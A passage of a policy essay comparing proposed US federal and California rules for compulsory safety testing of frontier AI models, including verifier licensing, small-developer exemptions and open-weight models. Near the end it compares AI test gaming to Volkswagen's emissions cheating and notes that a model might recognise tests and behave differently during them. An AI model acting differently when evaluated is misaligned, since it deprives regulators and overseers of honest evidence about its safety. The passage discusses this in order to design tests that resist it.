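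The bill lets companies release a model if the government misses its review deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar provision in another proposal, arguing that a testing requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. If each review occupies a team for 60 days, one team can finish about six a year. If companies submit 12 models, half will be released without a completed review. Removing the deadline would prevent this but let an understaffed agency delay releases indefinitely. A levy to pay for more staff would be better.

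A draft bill from Anthropic would explicitly require the largest developers to test for serious risks, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit powerful models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

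None of these proposals is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress has no clear consensus on the core ideas, and President Trump opposes rules he thinks would slow the industry. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' coming majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

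California may act sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the governor's recommendations for continuous oversight by independent evaluators and a state power to shut down a model in an emergency. The legislature returns on 7 December. However, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding such auditing rules.

### The case against compulsory tests, and the replies

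A test written into law can become useless within months. AISI's hardest cyber range was new when OpenAI's models solved it, and a statute takes far longer to change than a range does. Opponents can also argue that nobody yet knows what an adequate test is, particularly in biology. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the June draft, accepts this point and concludes that the government should license private verifiers to develop better methods.

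Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers compete without fixing one method in law. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed. But if companies choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat apparently did. Congress could instead set the goal and let an agency update the tests. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a Senate proposal of this kind, with federal standards and independent audits before release. Under either approach, outdated tests would be easier to replace than if a statute listed them.

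Small developers also bear a larger burden relative to their income. Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) similarly argues that a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would expose developers to lawsuits from several sources, and that smaller developers may lack the money to fight them.

Most current proposals therefore exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. This can leave gaps, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post about the June draft, notes that a well-funded developer with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, could avoid the audits. The July bill has the same gap because its threshold requires both high revenue and high spending. Anthropic's proposal has a better rule, which would cover a developer of very large models that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or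 spends more than $1 billion on research. Public funding could help smaller companies whose models are capable enough to need testing.

Foreign and open-weight models are harder to regulate. A US law can bind a foreign company that does business in America, but regulators can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If strict tests delayed American models, some customers might switch to models that nobody had tested.

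This argument supports testing open-weight models as well, but it is a weaker reason to exempt the leading closed models. Open-weight models trail them by several months in cyber ability, so defenders can learn from tests of closed models what abilities anyone will soon be able to download. Several months may be long enough to fix important software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Finally, companies may learn to pass a test without making their models safer. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An AI company could train a model on questions like those in the official test, or add a filter that blocks such questions but misses reworded versions.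 A model that recognises tests might also behave differently during them, even if no one at the company intended it.

Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Regulators could similarly buy ordinary access to a model after release and attack its safeguards without warning the company. They would need the company's cooperation for capability tests, but they could keep some tasks secret and replace them often. A company that can't predict the test has more reason to improve what the test is meant to measure.
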